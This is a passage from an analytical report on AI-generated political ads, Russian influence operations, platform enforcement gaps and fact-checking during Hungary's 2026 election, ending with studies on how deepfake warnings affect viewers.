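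Meta could have blocked candidates' pages from running any ads, since it knew who many of them were from identity checks under its old system. Liberties suggests that the wording of the policy may explain why it didn't. In the English version, any ad by, for or about a candidate counts as political. The Hungarian version can be read as covering such ads only if they also seek to influence an election, which would let a candidate advertise a talk about heating bills. The difference may just be a poor translation, but Meta's decisions in Hungary seem more consistent with the Hungarian version.

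Demény and colleagues and Political Capital both think that AI-generated videos pass Meta's filter more easily than ordinary ones. The NEM cartoon shows how that might work. In it, a fox warns the animals living along the river Tisza about a coming property tax. Hungarian adults would understand the reference to the Tisza party, but the video has no politician's face for software to detect. AI made such a cartoon faster and less expensive to produce, though a cartoonist could have drawn the same fox thirty years ago. The January count suggests that disguise was hardly necessary, because Fidesz candidates got most of their ads through by simply talking to a camera.

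NEM launched 183 political ads between the start of the ban and late March, according to a Political Capital count reported by Liberties. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, many only after they had reached a large audience. NEM resubmitted removed ads with small changes, and Meta did not block it from advertising. The ads cost at least 73 million forints, or about €200,000. Fidesz and its affiliates had been spending around €1 million a month before the ban. NEM was only one advertiser and its figure is a minimum, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much the paid campaign had shrunk.

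Meta had little reason to trust some advertisers. On 30 March someone opened a Facebook profile under the name Károly Spingler, using a Russian businessman's photograph, and within days the profile had launched at least 34 pro-government and anti-Tisza ads for about €5,000. According to Liberties, at least 6.8 million users saw the ads before Meta removed many of them. That would be more than four fifths of the Hungarian electorate, so the figure is almost certainly the sum of the separate ads' audiences.

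### Four pages in Pest County No. 5

The best-documented case comes from a constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 registered voters in five municipalities, where the Fidesz candidate was the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Between October and January, three new Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle, entertainment or local news outlets ran 1,257 ads for short videos featuring him. Meta classified 45 of the ads as political.

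*The Enforcement Gap*, a September 2026 paper by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues from Political Capital and the organisation Alliance4Europe, examined four other pages that aimed AI-generated videos at the same five municipalities. The researchers used Meta's Ad Library to collect all 662 ads the pages had placed.

| Page | Created | Ads | Ads ran | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not our war | 20 Dec 2025 | 379 | 16 Jan – 7 Mar | Realistic videos of the horrors of war |
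| Not our way | 27 Feb 2026 | 112 | 27 Feb – 7 Apr | Realistic war videos, several of them identical to those of Not our war |
| Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") | 19 Feb 2026 | 121 | 20 Feb – 10 Apr | Cartoon-style videos for the Two-Tailed Dog Party's candidate and against Tisza's |
| Tiszta Jövőt! ("For a Clean Future!") | 17 Feb 2026 | 50 | 18 Feb – 9 Apr | Realistic videos for the Democratic Coalition's candidate and against Tisza's |

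The last two pages posed as supporters of small opposition parties. Tiszta Jövőt! copied the Democratic Coalition's branding and showed lifelike AI versions of two real candidates. Kutyakalandok told opposition voters that Tisza only barked while the dog would bite, and that the Two-Tailed Dog Party would keep clubs open and legalise cannabis. Both parties denied any connection to the pages.

If the parties were telling the truth, the most likely purpose was to split the opposition vote, since every Tisza supporter who switched to the Dog Party would have helped Tuzson. This is an inference from who stood to gain, because nobody has identified the operators of any of the four pages. If that was the aim, it failed, as the Dog Party won less than 1% of the vote and Tisza's candidate beat Tuzson.

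Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim that the four pages had a common origin. The pages shared a target and a method, but several groups could have arrived at these separately. The evidence of a link is stronger for the two war pages, because they advertised identical videos and the second took over as the first was winding down. This does not prove a common origin, since anyone can copy a video from Facebook.

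### Fifty days of Kutyakalandok

The page Kutyakalandok published only ads, with no ordinary posts. It ran 121 ads for five videos, and Meta classified every ad as political. Yet the page had at least one ad running every day from 20 February to 10 April, two days before the vote.

The operators ran several ads for the same video at once, so that when Meta stopped one, others remained, and they kept launching new ones. Meta gives each ad its own number, and a relaunched ad seems to have entered its system as a new case, with no link to the identical video that Meta had stopped the day before.

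Between 30 March and 9 April, for example, the page placed 37 ads for the fourth video, which hinted that Tisza's candidate was comfortable with "Fidesz's robbery". It launched ten at once on 1, 5 and 8 April, and one or two at a time on five other days. Each ad ran for one to three days. The number running together peaked at 17 on 8 April, and at least one was always running until the last day, when Meta had cleared them all.

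Across the five videos, Voltsichina and colleagues looked at 116 ads that could have had a successor. In 111 cases, or 96%, the page launched another ad for the same video on the day the earlier one ended or the day after. The operators often launched ten ads at a time, so the 111 replacements represent fewer than 111 separate decisions to defy Meta.

Some of the ads that were replaced may have reached the end of the period their buyers had paid for, rather than being removed. The Ad Library gives the first and last day of each ad but not the hour or, in many cases, the reason it ended. It also doesn't record when Meta classified an ad as political, and the researchers several times saw the label appear on an ad that had already stopped running. So nobody outside Meta can work out how quickly it recognised these ads. The more important finding, that the ads ran for fifty days without a break,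 doesn't depend on any of this.

### Removed from one page, relaunched from another

Meta got better at stopping ads from the page Not our war. It removed one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of the 233 launched in February, and 65 of the 76 launched in March. Most of the change came in late February. By the middle of that month, according to Liberties, Meta had removed only 15 of the page's first 129 ads, reportedly for violent images and not for their politics. Lakmusz's article about the page, published on 20 February, may have helped, but the data do not show why Meta's decisions changed.

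The reason Meta gave for a removal affected what the operators did next. In one of the page's videos, the army takes an expectant father by force, he dies, and the mother weeps at his grave with the baby in her arms. The page launched ten identical ads for the video on 6 February. Meta removed five within four days for graphic violence, and the other five ran until 23 February.

The operators responded by replacing the opening, in which a military helicopter is shot down, with the mother's ultrasound scan. The video still contained violence later on. Meta then began removing the ads as political, a problem that changing the opening could not fix, and the operators went back to the original version and kept relaunching it.

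Another video shows even more clearly how little one decision affected the next. A young husband and wife own a pair of mugs marked "Mr." and "Mrs." He becomes a soldier and someone shoots him dead as he drinks from his. She drops hers when the death notice arrives. The video went out in five waves:

1. On 31 January Not our war launched nine ads for it, some aimed at the whole country and some at the constituency. They reached few people, and Voltsichina and colleagues think they were a test. Meta stopped none of them.
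2. On 24 February the same page launched ten more. By 28 February Meta had removed all ten as prohibited political ads.
3. On 27 February, with those removals under way, someone created the page Not our way. The next day it launched a single ad for the same video. This ad ran until 24 March, when Meta removed it as political. By then it had reached 76,831 accounts.
4. On 19 March, while that ad was still running, Not our way launched five more, one for each municipality. Meta had stopped them all by 24 March.
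5. On 26 March it launched another five. Meta stopped these after three days, and the page did not advertise the video again.

This example is stronger evidence than the Kutyakalandok average because the Ad Library gives the political-ads rule as the reason for the removals in the last four waves, which rules out expiry. Meta had decided by 28 February that paying to promote this video broke its rules, but it kept taking money to promote it for more than three weeks. Meta could have caught the third wave by recognising that it had seen the video before, without a new judgement about what counts as political or any ability to detect AI.

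The removals on 23 and 24 March suggest that Meta eventually connected the ads within Not our way, but Voltsichina and colleagues found no sign that it ever connected the two pages.

The similarity between the 76,831 accounts and the 76,000 registered voters is a coincidence and does not mean that the whole constituency saw the mugs. Meta counts accounts, not voters, and it infers where users are instead of looking up where they are registered to vote. Kutyakalandok's most successful ad reached 158,687 accounts, more than twice the electorate it was aimed at, so a good part of that audience must have been unable to vote there. The number of local voters who saw any of these videos is unknown. It was probably large, but "reached" can mean a second or two on a screen. The Ad Library also does not show whether those users saw a label saying that AI had made the video.

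### Meta's answer

Meta does not seem to have replied publicly to *The Enforcement Gap*. Four days before the election, though, it responded to similar findings in Euronews' *Orbán's Fidesz bypassing Meta's political advertising rules, researchers warn* (2026). A spokesperson said that Meta did not allow ads about social issues, elections and politics in the EU, and that it rejected them once it had been alerted to them and had confirmed the violation. Meta still held this position in September, when The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same problem in Ireland.

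Meta was much faster by April than it had been in October, and it removed most of the items that Hungarian monitors reported to it. But its policy of acting "once made aware" relies on other people to find violations. In Cyprus, which voted in May, Carolan reports that less than 1% of the political ads researchers identified on Meta came down while they were still running. The researchers then met the company, and 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. They estimated that their whole project had taken two people about a month each. In the case of the mugs, Meta already knew about the video because it had removed the same one itself.

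Platforms can check the advertiser as well as the ad. Google does more of this, and the Cypriot researchers found only one advertiser there who had broken its ban, with 15 ads. In Hungary, however, Political Capital reported 15 ads for a government petition that were nearly identical to ones Meta had taken down, and Google removed none of them. Google's wider performance is very hard to assess because it deletes prohibited ads from its public archive once it has stopped them. After its ban began, it also moved 60–70% of the past year's ads by major Hungarian parties into non-political categories, including "Home & Garden".

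Checking advertisers would easily have caught the fourteen Fidesz candidates, because their names were on the ballot. Kutyakalandok would have been harder to catch, because Meta would have had to find out who was really paying for the ads. Five months after the election, nobody outside the company had done so.

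## Russian operations, fake news sites and disputed recordings

While the anonymous ads were running in Pest County No. 5, journalists reported that Russia had plans to keep Orbán in office, and researchers traced a series of fake news stories to known Russian groups. The plans and the stories may well be connected, but nobody has shown that the people named in the plans produced any of the content the researchers found.

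### The plans journalists reported

On 6 March the investigative site VSquare published *Putin’s GRU-linked Election Fixers Are Already in Budapest to Help Orbán* (Panyi, 2026), which reported that Moscow had sent a three-person team to Budapest on behalf of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The information came from unnamed national security sources in three European countries. They said Sergei Kiriyenko, Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff, was overseeing the operation. They also said Western agencies had identified all three people, but it was unclear whether the team had started work.

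Five days later the Financial Times described a different plan, in a report republished by The Irish Times as *Kremlin backs covert campaign to keep Viktor Orban in power* (2026). The plan came from the Social Design Agency, a Russian media consultancy under Western sanctions for Doppelgänger, an earlier campaign of fake news and deepfakes against Ukraine. In late 2025 the agency proposed that influential Hungarians post memes, videos and infographics designed in Russia that would present Orbán as a strong leader and a friend of Donald Trump, and Magyar as a "Brussels puppet". The agency identified about 50 pro-Orbán figures and about 30 opposition figures who might spread the material. It planned to approach influencers through go-betweens because, it wrote, open Russian support "could have the opposite effect".

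The Russian embassy rejected the VSquare report and criticised Magyar for campaigning on it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian intelligence allegedly deploys team to Budapest embassy to sway elections* (2026). The Hungarian government called the Financial Times story a "leftwing fake accusation". DW reported that the government told a confidential meeting of parliament's National Security Committee that it could not confirm the Russian team was in the country.

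The Financial Times had the stronger evidence because it could quote from the proposal itself, while Panyi relied on what officials told him. The Washington Post later confirmed the story of the GRU team, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary Votes. Moscow Decides?* (2026), a pre-election commentary. That makes the story more credible, though reporters who speak to several European services may be hearing the same intelligence more than once. The Post also reported an internal document of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, proposing a staged attack on Orbán to turn voters' attention from the economy to security. The attack, known in the document as "the Gamechanger", never took place.

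It is also unclear whether the Social Design Agency carried out its plan. In *Disinformation update*, a review of Russian campaigns up to late March, the Gnida Project noted that nobody had yet reported any activity by the agency in the Hungarian election. Veridica's *The Russian Playbook* (2026), an opinion piece from the final days of the campaign, nonetheless presents the plan as carried out, saying the agency "ran" a pro-Fidesz campaign. But the lack of reports doesn't prove much, because a Russian meme posted by a Hungarian influencer would look like any other pro-Fidesz post.

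### Storm-1516's invented newspapers

The evidence about Storm-1516 is much better. Clemson University researchers first identified this Russian propaganda group in 2023, and Microsoft named it. Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026) cites US sanctions documents and a Washington Post investigation that tie the group to the GRU.

Its usual method is to register a website that looks like a news outlet and publish an accusation there without evidence. A video repeats the accusation, and a network of accounts spreads the video and the link. In Hungary the operators sometimes also bought Facebook ads, which they had seldom done elsewhere.

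| Launched | False story | Supposed source | People reached by Facebook ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb | Gábor Iványi, a pastor who criticises Orbán, abused children | A new site called "Investigative Report" | Nearly 100,000 |
| 19 Mar | Ruszin-Szendi helped recruit Hungarians to fight for Ukraine | A new site called Hirekhub24 | At least 100,000 in a week |
| About 23 Mar | Magyar insulted Trump and promised to cancel deals with the US | A copy of the Euronews site | No ads reported |
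| 28 Mar | Tisza's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, trafficked people for Jeffrey Epstein | A new site called 24veritas | No ads reported |
| By 10 Apr | Magyar would bring back conscription | An image imitating a news broadcast | More than 20,000 |

The Iványi and Ruszin-Szendi stories each appear to have had a reach of around 100,000, although EDMO's brief could be read as giving that figure for both combined. Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures* reports nearly 100,000 for the Iványi ads alone, and Desmarais (2026), in *‘Fabricating proof’*, gives at least 100,000 for the ads about Ruszin-Szendi. The pages that placed these ads called themselves a tyre dealer and an equestrian group, and the page that placed the conscription ads called itself a beauty salon.

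The Gnida Project, a group of open-source investigators, attributed all five stories to Storm-1516. It identifies Storm-1516's work by signs such as new fake sites, a particular kind of video, and accounts that have spread Storm-1516 material before. Most of the Hungarian videos were vertical and had unusual dimensions. The Gnida Project told Paternoster (2026, *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections*) that this suggested Storm-1516 had used a contractor who knew the country, as it had elsewhere. The investigators described Storm-1516 as only the likely source of some other material, including a fabricated video in which Magyar stands up in church with dirty trousers, supposedly because of drugs.

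Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Hungary for more?*, a Clemson University report (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), describes a coordinated operation "aligned with" Storm-1516, and Defense One (2026) quotes the researchers' count of 11 false narratives. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, linked six new websites to the group, all registered within two weeks. The circumstantial case is good, but no one has found an order or a payment, and a competent imitator could copy the group's habits.

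AI played a secondary role in these stories. The fake Euronews video put an AI-generated voice over real pictures, but registering a website and inventing a crime don't require AI. The article about Iványi was in poor Hungarian and cited no sources, but paid ads still brought it to nearly 100,000 people.

Russian state media have also reported on the fake Euronews video. TASS's *Analysis shows active use of AI-generated content for voter manipulation in Hungary* (2026) relays a study by the "Global Fact-Checking Network", which, like TASS, is linked to the Russian state and so to one side of this dispute. The study correctly calls the video a fake and adds that the forgers dubbed a woman's voice over footage of a speech Magyar gave on 22 March. But it does not mention Storm-1516, and it concludes that manipulation came "from across the political spectrum", giving the opposition outlet Ellenszél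 as its named example. Ellenszél did publish deceptive videos, but the TASS article does not mention that researchers had traced the fake Euronews report to Russia, or that Fidesz had published AI videos.

None of the three stories that Lakmusz examined for EDMO's brief (about Iványi, Ruszin-Szendi and Forsthoffer) reached the mainstream Hungarian media. The story of the supposed insult to Trump spread more widely on X, but it isn't clear that many Hungarians were involved. Euronews (2026) found that largely anonymous accounts in the United States and Africa had posted the video in quick succession with similar captions. Murray and colleagues describe influencers who were probably paid and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. Several Storm-1516 stories received thousands of reposts, but if the operators bought many of them, the count reflects their spending more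 than the size of their audience.

The conscription ads repeated a claim that Fidesz and its allies had been making since October. Most of the people the ads reached were over 50, too old to be called up but likely to worry about sons and grandsons. Paternoster found no evidence that Fidesz was behind the ads. The Russian version reached just over 20,000 people, while the ads for NEM's Santa Claus video alone had reached at least 1.9 million.

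### Matryoshka's borrowed logos

Matryoshka, another Russian operation, makes short videos that look like reports from well-known organisations. One video with Microsoft's logo claimed that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian airports and banks. Another, supposedly from Le Monde, accused a Ukrainian artist of poisoning Hungarian dogs. Others claimed that Ukraine was preparing a coup in Budapest.

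Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian bots, linked these videos to Matryoshka. It described its evidence in *How Kremlin disinformation targets Hungary's election* (2026), published by The Kyiv Independent, whose logo appeared on one of the fakes. Abandoned and probably hacked accounts posted the videos on X, apparently in a timed sequence, and most of the claims were reused from earlier Matryoshka campaigns. The coup videos were unrelated stock footage under a borrowed logo that an editor could have put together long before generative AI.

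Most of the posts on X showed around 100,000 views each, but Antibot4Navalny considers nearly all of those views artificial and estimates about 100 genuine views per video. The posts that EDMO's brief describes were all in English, and the stories did not catch on in Hungary.

The videos may have been aimed at fact-checkers as well as Hungarian voters. Lakmusz received links to them from suspicious email accounts, and its article *The Matryoshka's operation has been activated* suggests that Matryoshka probably sent them. Debunking a video that nobody has watched gives it publicity and makes the operation look more important than it is. This might suit an organisation that wants to impress its paymasters in Moscow.

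### The 105 TikTok accounts

Orbán often spoke to supporters through live broadcasts on TikTok, where viewers could post comments. Journalists at Context, a Romanian investigative outlet, and analysts at the company Qriton collected the comments from 19 of these broadcasts between 18 and 29 March. Biro, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *CIB Analysis*, report 257,667 comments by 12,558 users. The same pieces of text appeared hundreds or thousands of times within a single broadcast. Biro and colleagues think the purpose was to crowd out real discussion, since repeating a slogan that often would change few people's minds.

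Context identified a network of 105 accounts that seemed to be acting together. Voltsichina and colleagues report that Political Capital referred the accounts to TikTok, which replied that it had found no current violations. The 105 accounts are less than 1% of the users in the sample, and the total of 257,667 comments includes ordinary comments as well as copied ones, so it does not measure the network's output.

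Nobody has publicly identified who ran the accounts. Repeated text is good evidence that people or programs were working from a script, but it doesn't show who wrote it. Biro and colleagues see signs of automation, but automated accounts could have belonged to a Russian operation or to a Hungarian contractor. Some of the repetition could have come from real supporters, since Fidesz used its Facebook groups to send members to particular posts with instructions to like, share and comment. A Romanian outlet discovered the network, but that doesn't show where the network came from.

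The same uncertainty applies to other TikTok networks, which posted AI videos and were separate from the 105 commenting accounts. In *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, Lee and Roache (2026) of the ratings company NewsGuard found 34 anonymous accounts with about 10 million views. Their videos included invented newsreaders, talking animals and a synthetic Johnny Depp who complained about what Magyar would do to electricity prices. TikTok confirmed that the accounts belonged to a "covert influence operation", but Lee and Roache could not trace its origin.

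Of the 34 accounts, 22 were created within two days in January, before the GRU team reportedly reached Budapest in February. This is weak evidence against the team's involvement, though Russians elsewhere could have set them up. Just before the vote, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* described another network of about 80 TikTok and Facebook pages, whose roughly 3,000 videos spread the ruling party's messages. The covert networks that relied most on AI have not been firmly attributed to Russia.

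### The Szijjártó recordings and the liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people caught on genuine recordings, who can say the recording is fake and hope voters believe them. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Hungary in April 2026 seemed like a place where this could work, since Fidesz politicians had spent months showing voters how easily AI could fabricate statements by Magyar.

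On 31 March a group of investigative outlets including VSquare published recordings of phone calls between Péter Szijjártó, Hungary's foreign minister, and Sergei Lavrov, his Russian counterpart. A second batch followed on 8 April, four days before the vote. The calls dated from 2023 to 2025. In the first batch, Szijjártó discussed getting relatives of Russian oligarchs off the EU's sanctions lists. In the second, according to Veridica, he used a break in a European Council meeting to brief Lavrov on talks about Ukraine's accession to the EU. Lavrov replied, "Sometimes good-willed direct blackmailing is the best option." Szijjártó also promised to send him an EU document through Hungary's embassy in Moscow.

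"Foreign intelligence services have been continuously wiretapping my phone calls," Szijjártó wrote. He complained that the recordings had come out a week and a half before the election, but did not call them fake. Veridica quotes this in its discussion of the second batch, but he was probably responding to the first, since the timing fits 31 March much better. His complaint about wiretapping implies that the calls took place, so it comes close to confirming that the first recordings were real. It does not settle whether every clip in either batch was complete and unedited.

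Other politicians also treated the calls as genuine. The Irish prime minister called their content "very sinister", the European Commission asked for an explanation, and Magyar accused Szijjártó of treason. Neither Veridica nor the Heinrich Böll Foundation mentions any official who disputed the calls' authenticity or any forensic examination of them.

Veridica argues that the government did something similar to the liar's dividend, if not strictly the same, by attacking the source of the recordings instead of their content. Voters who see a documented investigation as "foreign interference", like Matryoshka's videos, may ignore both. The Justice Ministry also filed an espionage complaint against Panyi, the journalist who had broken the story of the GRU team.

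Veridica is right about the tactic, but it overstates the effect on voters by calling it "paralysis". It offers no evidence for this, and the poll it cites had Tisza ahead by 19 points. Szijjártó's complaint may have some merit. If a foreign service recorded a minister's calls and leaked them just before an election, that would be foreign interference even if every word was real. It would justify asking who leaked the calls, but not doubting what he said in them.

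Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, came closer to the strict version of the liar's dividend when he told the Financial Times that the newspaper was probably drawing "mistaken conclusions based on a fake". If the Social Design Agency's proposal is genuine, his answer is a clear attempt to discredit real evidence by calling it fake, and it didn't require a deepfake. Readers had only a few quoted phrases to judge by, which are much easier to cast doubt on than recordings of a minister's own voice.

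### How much of it was domestic

After the election, Euronews reported an estimate by Szilárd Teczár, an experienced fact-checker at Lakmusz, that at least 90% of the disinformation in the campaign had originated in Hungary. Teczár added that the domestic share could be even higher if one considered reach and impact. His estimate is not based on a count, which would require deciding whether a false story with fifty copies is one item or fifty, and how to treat anonymous networks. Lakmusz also concentrates on what Hungarians see, so it might miss some English-language material on X, though that material would matter less to the election result.

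Teczár seems about right, judging by the available numbers. Even if all 34 TikTok accounts that NewsGuard identified were Russian, their 10 million views would make up only about a tenth of the total, since the catalogued videos from Fidesz and NEM were played roughly 90 million times. The comparison is rough because the platforms count views differently and not every video was false. It also leaves out the billboards, the television news and the questionnaires about the invented Tisza tax, which would raise the domestic share.

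Some material was made in Hungary but amplified from abroad. A Facebook post by the pro-Orbán tabloid Ripost, with its false, AI-generated picture of the Ukrainian cash convoy, collected 130,000 reactions within days, mostly from users abroad, according to The Irish Times. The foreign reactions may have come from a seller of fake likes.

Reuters' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote* (2026) describes a similar overlap. Researchers at Vox Harbor found coordinated pro-Orbán posts on Telegram, which relatively few Hungarians use, and argued that the stories then spread to other platforms. Reuters found hundreds of posts on Facebook and X with the same themes and often identical headlines. The matching headlines show that someone was copying, but not who copied whom, and Fidesz did not need Moscow's help to come up with verbal attacks on Ukraine.

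Botond Feledy, a Hungarian foreign policy analyst, told Lakmusz that people worry too much about Russian videos swinging half a million votes on election day and too little about years of work to divide society and spread conspiracy theories. A tally of one campaign's false stories cannot measure this long-term influence. If the Social Design Agency's plan had worked as intended, the tally would have missed that too, because every post would have come from a Hungarian account and counted towards the domestic 90%.

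## What fact-checkers did and what they left alone

If Teczár is right that at least nine tenths of the disinformation came from inside Hungary, most of the checking fell to the few people who could do it in Hungarian. Lakmusz, where Teczár is editor-in-chief, opened in January 2022 as the country's first website devoted to fact-checking. The news agency AFP provided training during the project that set up Lakmusz, and publishes its own checks on the site. Both are among the six members of the Hungarian Digital Media Observatory (HDMO), EDMO's Hungarian hub. According to Political Capital's *Fact-checks, disinformation-related research and e-learning materials*, Lakmusz and AFP check claims, Political Capital and the media monitor Mérték study how disinformation spreads, and Idea Foundation trains people to use media more carefully.

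Neither newsroom seems to have published a staffing figure or a count of its election checks. At least four journalists wrote the English-language articles that Lakmusz published between February and May 2026. Lakmusz also produced ten weekly digests of the campaign for foreign readers, the last five days after the vote.

### From the clip back to the speech

Much of what Lakmusz corrected was selectively edited or misquoted, so its fact-checkers often had to find the full recording. In February Szijjártó accused Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, of a "pro-war" statement about "Troops on the ground, jets in the air, ships on the Black Sea". Rutte did say those words, but according to EDMO's pre-election brief, Szijjártó had joined two sentences from different parts of the speech, and Rutte had been describing what some allies offered for a peacekeeping mission if there was a peace agreement.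 In March several Fidesz politicians did much the same to Manfred Weber. They joined his remark that the EU was on Ukraine's side to a later one about Magyar and the fight against right-wing populism, so that Weber seemed to "admit" fighting on Ukraine's front line alongside Magyar.

The same method works when AI is involved. *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'* (Malashenko, 2026), a fact-check for the American site Lead Stories, compared the fake Euronews report with the full recording of the rally, in which Magyar says nothing of the kind. Detection software might have flagged the AI narration, but checking what Magyar had said required the recording.

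Some claims involve no footage. In January, Orbán said a European Commission report called for ending a loan scheme for young workers, but the report says only that the loan "might be less effective" for young people with less education. Anonymous networks take longer to investigate. Lakmusz mapped nearly a hundred fake Facebook profiles that shared family photos and teased one another between pro-government posts, and it listed them in a table for readers to inspect. Forty-nine of the profiles were members of a public group supporting Orbán's Warriors' Club.

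Fact-checkers could also pass urgent material to the platforms through the Rapid Response System, a temporary reporting channel for the election. But according to the Oversight Board (2026), no outside fact-checker reviewed or rated the AI video of Magyar fuming about campaign calls.

Lakmusz exposed the cut in the conscription quotation on 15 October 2025, only two days after Fidelitas launched its petition. NEM's AI video and the government's pamphlet for pensioners repeated the quotation anyway. The correction was public, but it gave Fidesz no reason to stop, and pensioners who read the pamphlet were unlikely to look for it.

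### The picture of the cash convoy

Ripost published an AI image of the Ukrainian cash transport. The case is worth following from start to finish, partly because some of the fact-checking went wrong.

Pro-government media illustrated news of the convoy, which was travelling from Austria to Ukraine, with pictures of the supposed arrest and of a van full of money and gold bars. On 7 March the Hungarian site Vastagbőr wrote on Facebook that Ripost's images were AI-generated, and Serhii Sydorenko, the editor of European Pravda, also warned about them.

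A fact-checker can test such a picture by looking for flaws in it or by comparing it with the real thing. AAP FactCheck, an Australian service, did both when it examined AI images of Budapest after the election. One showed a kebab stall at the city's Great Market Hall, with garbled lettering, overly smooth clothes and distorted vehicles in the background. A reverse image search found the real photograph on which the fake was based, and the brickwork around the fake's windows did not match the building on Google Street View. Comparison is the more reliable test because each new generation of software makes fewer visible mistakes. In the convoy case, the government's own footage made comparison possible.

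Lakmusz's *A van full of cash and a little help from the Russians*, published on 10 March, adds that many of the foreign users who reacted to the posts had Scandinavian or Asian-sounding names and were "almost certainly fake profiles". It also addresses the accusation of money laundering that the picture was used to support. Austrian and Ukrainian authorities and banks confirmed that transports like this one had been standard procedure since the full-scale invasion. Checking the accusation mattered more than checking the picture, because Ripost could have replaced the picture with a genuine photograph and kept the story.

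The mistake concerned who was responsible. Krychkovska and Tyshchenko (2026), in *Russian propaganda spreads fake news about Ukrainian cash-in-transit guards, Hungarian factcheckers say*, presented Vastagbőr's finding as the discovery of a Russian campaign. Kyiv Independent's *Russia-linked disinformation campaign targets Ukraine amid tensions with Hungary* did the same. Yet both name the publisher as Ripost, a tabloid they say Fidesz controlled and funded. Lakmusz also attributes the image to Ripost, and its account contains no evidence of Russian involvement. Readers abroad were correctly told that the picture was fake, but they were also told that it was part of a Russian campaign, which nobody had established.

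### Why Lakmusz did not check the fiction

Lakmusz left the execution film and the red telephone video unchecked because they were so easy to recognise as AI-generated. EDMO's brief adds that this was true even for people who know little about the technology. Lakmusz did report on the paid ads for the telephone video and on the anonymous pages with similar war videos.

This seems a reasonable choice for a small newsroom. Fact-checking the execution film would have meant reporting that no such soldier had died, when few people can have believed that one had. The film's message that a Tisza government would send Hungarians to war was false, and Lakmusz did check the doctored quotations that Fidesz used to support it.

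But the brief itself cites experts who warn that AI content can have a strong emotional effect on people who know it isn't real. Political Capital (2026) goes further, maintaining that deepfakes can affect emotions and opinions even when viewers feel prepared for them or later learn that they are false. If so, Lakmusz was measuring the wrong thing, because a video that nobody takes for real footage could still change what people think of Magyar. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler similarly complain in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers in the field often judge deception by how credible a video seems and so overlook false beliefs and changes of attitude.

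### Deepfakes shown with a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested what happens when people know in advance that a video is fake. They made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before.

In the first experiment, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and then watched a minute of what looked like secretly filmed footage from a bar. Seventy-five were warned that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and then saw a deepfake of Carter admitting to taking a bribe. The other 100 saw a control version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group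 0.87. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

Some of them may have disbelieved the warning. But 52 of the 75 said the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added a real version of the film and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a different sort of offence, with a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table shows the share of each group that believed the confession and cited the video as a reason.

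| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

In the second experiment, the specific warning nearly halved the share of people who relied on the deepfake, to 47.1%, but this was still far above the 10.4% in the control group. Clark and Lewandowsky write that "most participants" relied on a flagged deepfake, which slightly overstates the result for this group. Fewer people also believed the official's real confession after a warning falsely called it a deepfake, a small-scale example of the liar's dividend.

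The general warning made people less willing to believe the confession, even in the real film, but no more likely to say that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings for that reason. They also think regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes, because flagging them is not enough.

These results have limits. The groups in the second and third experiments were small, with 34 to 60 members each. Carter and the deepfake were both fictional, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the written answers, but they cannot rule it out. Unlike the participants, who had no prior opinion of Carter, Hungarian voters already had opinions about Magyar.

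The experiments used a realistic confession, which resembles the video in which Magyar appears to announce pension cuts. The execution film and the cartoon fox contain no confession, so viewers might react to them quite differently. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on labels for realistic deepfakes than against Lakmusz's decision not to fact-check fictional videos. It may also overstate how much fact-checks help, since every participant in the warned groups saw the warning just before the video. Somebody who saw the pension video on Facebook might have come across a correction days later, or never.

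Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, found a similar result in a larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). They showed people in Britain a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants. A deepfake warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but belief remained higher than in a group that had seen no video. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on another study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation.

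*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports more reassuring results from an experiment with 443 people. Home-made deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut the reported intention to vote for a politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories once the researchers had explained the deception. Fact-checkers cannot give every voter such an explanation, but the comparison with text gives reason to doubt that video is especially powerful.

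### Warning voters in advance

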